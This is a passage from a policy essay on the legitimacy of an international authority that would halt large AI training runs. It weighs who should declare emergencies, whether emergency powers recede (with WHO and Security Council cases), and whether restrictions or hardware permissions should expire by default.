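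The exception requires evidence that an institution can and will correct its officials' failings, but an institution without integrity probably lacks ways to do so. It could still qualify if the will to reform came from elsewhere, such as a new director or member governments that control the budget. If an American exemption had corrupted a halt authority, and Washington could veto any reform, it would be hard to say where that will might come from.

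The exception also does not mention the epistemic virtues, so an authority that asked people to overlook its unfair trials would still have to give them the information they needed to judge its excuse. That makes sense, because without that information they would have to take the authority's word that there was an emergency.

### Who declares the emergency

A halt authority would be the main source of evidence about the danger used to excuse its failings. It would test the models, hold the secret research and know which projects its inspectors had found. If its own estimate decided whether the danger excused those failings, it could excuse them by raising the estimate. This could happen even if its officials were honest, because people who spend their days looking for signs of catastrophe may come to overestimate the danger.

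Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen argue in *WHO decides on the exception?* that when people come to treat an issue as a global threat, an international body can gain the authority both to define emergencies and to guide the response. During the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, for example, the World Health Organization (WHO) warned travellers away from affected regions without its members' authorisation. The paper also describes an "emergency trap", in which such bodies' emergency powers make further emergency politics easier.

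Someone else should therefore make the decision. An independent scientific panel with access to the secret evidence could estimate the danger and report whether an alternative had become feasible. Whether the danger was serious enough to excuse a particular injustice is a moral and political judgement, so the panel should not make it. A conference of all the treaty's members could vote on that question after hearing from the people who had suffered the injustice.

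The conference should vote on whether the emergency still justifies trials without lawyers, not on whether to keep the limit on training. If it decided that the emergency no longer justified them, the limit could stay in force while governments retried or released the researchers. If one vote decided both questions, members who feared superintelligence would feel obliged to accept the excuse for the trials, however weak it was.

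### Whether emergency powers recede

Leniency in an emergency is much easier to accept if it ends with the emergency. But in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) finds that the powers organisations openly take during a crisis tend to become permanent. He calls such a move an "authority leap", as distinct from "mission creep", in which an organisation expands its tasks slowly and quietly. An authority leap weakens the checks on the organisation, the legal protection of the people it governs, or both. During the euro crisis, for example, the European Central Bank became a lender of last resort to governments, a role that the EU's treaties had rather explicitly denied it.

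The evidence is more mixed than that suggests. Summarising his book on the subject in E-IR's *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, he compares cases that ended differently:

| Emergency power | What happened later |
|---|---|
| After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council imposed permanent legal obligations on all states | It legislated again in other fields, and the practice became normal |
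| The Security Council blacklisted terrorism suspects without giving them a legal remedy | Critics won better procedures |
| The WHO took on new powers during the SARS outbreak | Its members made many of them permanent |
| The WHO took emergency measures against swine flu | A backlash led to several restrictions on its authority |

The most powerful states wanted to keep both of the Security Council's powers, so their wishes cannot explain why only one of them shrank. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the outcome depends on which side can make the more credible argument about proportionality. Defenders of a power do well when people still feel threatened and the measures seem to work, while opponents do well when the measures violate widely accepted individual rights. Terrorism still seemed an urgent threat in 2004, when the Council legislated to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists,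 and that legislation restricted only states. The blacklists had taken away individuals' right to a hearing, and the fight over them was fiercest between 2006 and 2012, when the fear had faded.

These are only a few cases, and it is easy to see afterwards which argument was more persuasive. But if the explanation is right, a halt authority's limits on training would probably last, because they fall on companies and governments rather than individuals and the threat would be slow to fade. Critics of a halt could also never show that a model was less dangerous than people feared if nobody was allowed to train it, whereas the WHO's critics could point out that swine flu had been milder than expected.

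Powers over researchers would be more likely to shrink, because interrogations and unfair trials violate rights that nearly everyone accepts. Even so, the Security Council kept its blacklists, and made them fairer only after European judges had refused to enforce them. A halt authority whose members had no independent courts would face much less of that pressure.

An emergency power can also last for good reasons. The WHO's members decided together to keep many of the powers it had taken during SARS, which gave those powers the basis in consent they had lacked. Under the Complex Standard, institutions are expected to change, so not every emergency power has to end. A power that becomes permanent simply because nobody had to decide whether to keep it is more worrying.

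### Restrictions that expire and permission that expires

Both designs force someone to decide, but they have opposite defaults. Under the MIRI draft, an urgent new restriction expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This applies to changes in the training limits, the size of cluster that counts as large and the boundaries of restricted research. In the signature scheme, permission to use the hardware expires every week, so use is restricted if nobody acts.

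Suppose researchers discover a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual compute. The Director-General lowers the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, but the Council cannot agree to keep the change. On the thirty-first day the old limit returns, although the method is as dangerous as before. The American and Chinese inspectors must still approve any run between the two limits, which limits the danger. A change in cluster size has no such protection. If the Director-General had required owners to declare clusters of more than four H100s instead of more than sixteen, clusters of five to sixteen would again go undeclared when the change lapsed.

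The thirty-day rule also has two gaps that could make an emergency measure permanent. Once the Council approves a change, it has no further expiry date, so a single decision made during a scare could last for decades. The draft also does not forbid the Director-General from reissuing a change the day after it lapses. The treaty could require new evidence for a repeat and make the Council renew its approval every six months. It could also rule out criminal penalties during the first thirty days, so that a researcher could not go to prison for breaking a rule the Council never accepted.

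The signature scheme instead guards against failing to halt. If people are slow to recognise a danger, or their institutions collapse, the hardware stops without anyone ordering it. But the same rule makes the emergency power the default. A halt never lapses, and a body could prolong one by continuing to withhold its signature.

The better default depends on which mistake would be harder to repair. If a training run might be catastrophic, it is safer to let permission expire, because a delayed run can start later. It is also safer to let restrictions on a person expire when the case for them is in doubt, because months spent in prison or under surveillance can't be returned. An authority could use both rules by requiring a laboratory to get fresh permission for each stage of a large run, and by ending a ban on a researcher's work or travel after thirty days unless an independent judge extended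 it.

The excuse for the authority's own failings should expire too. If the members accepted unfair trials for one year because of the emergency, the authority would have that year to set up a tribunal. If it did not, it would have to ask for their consent again.
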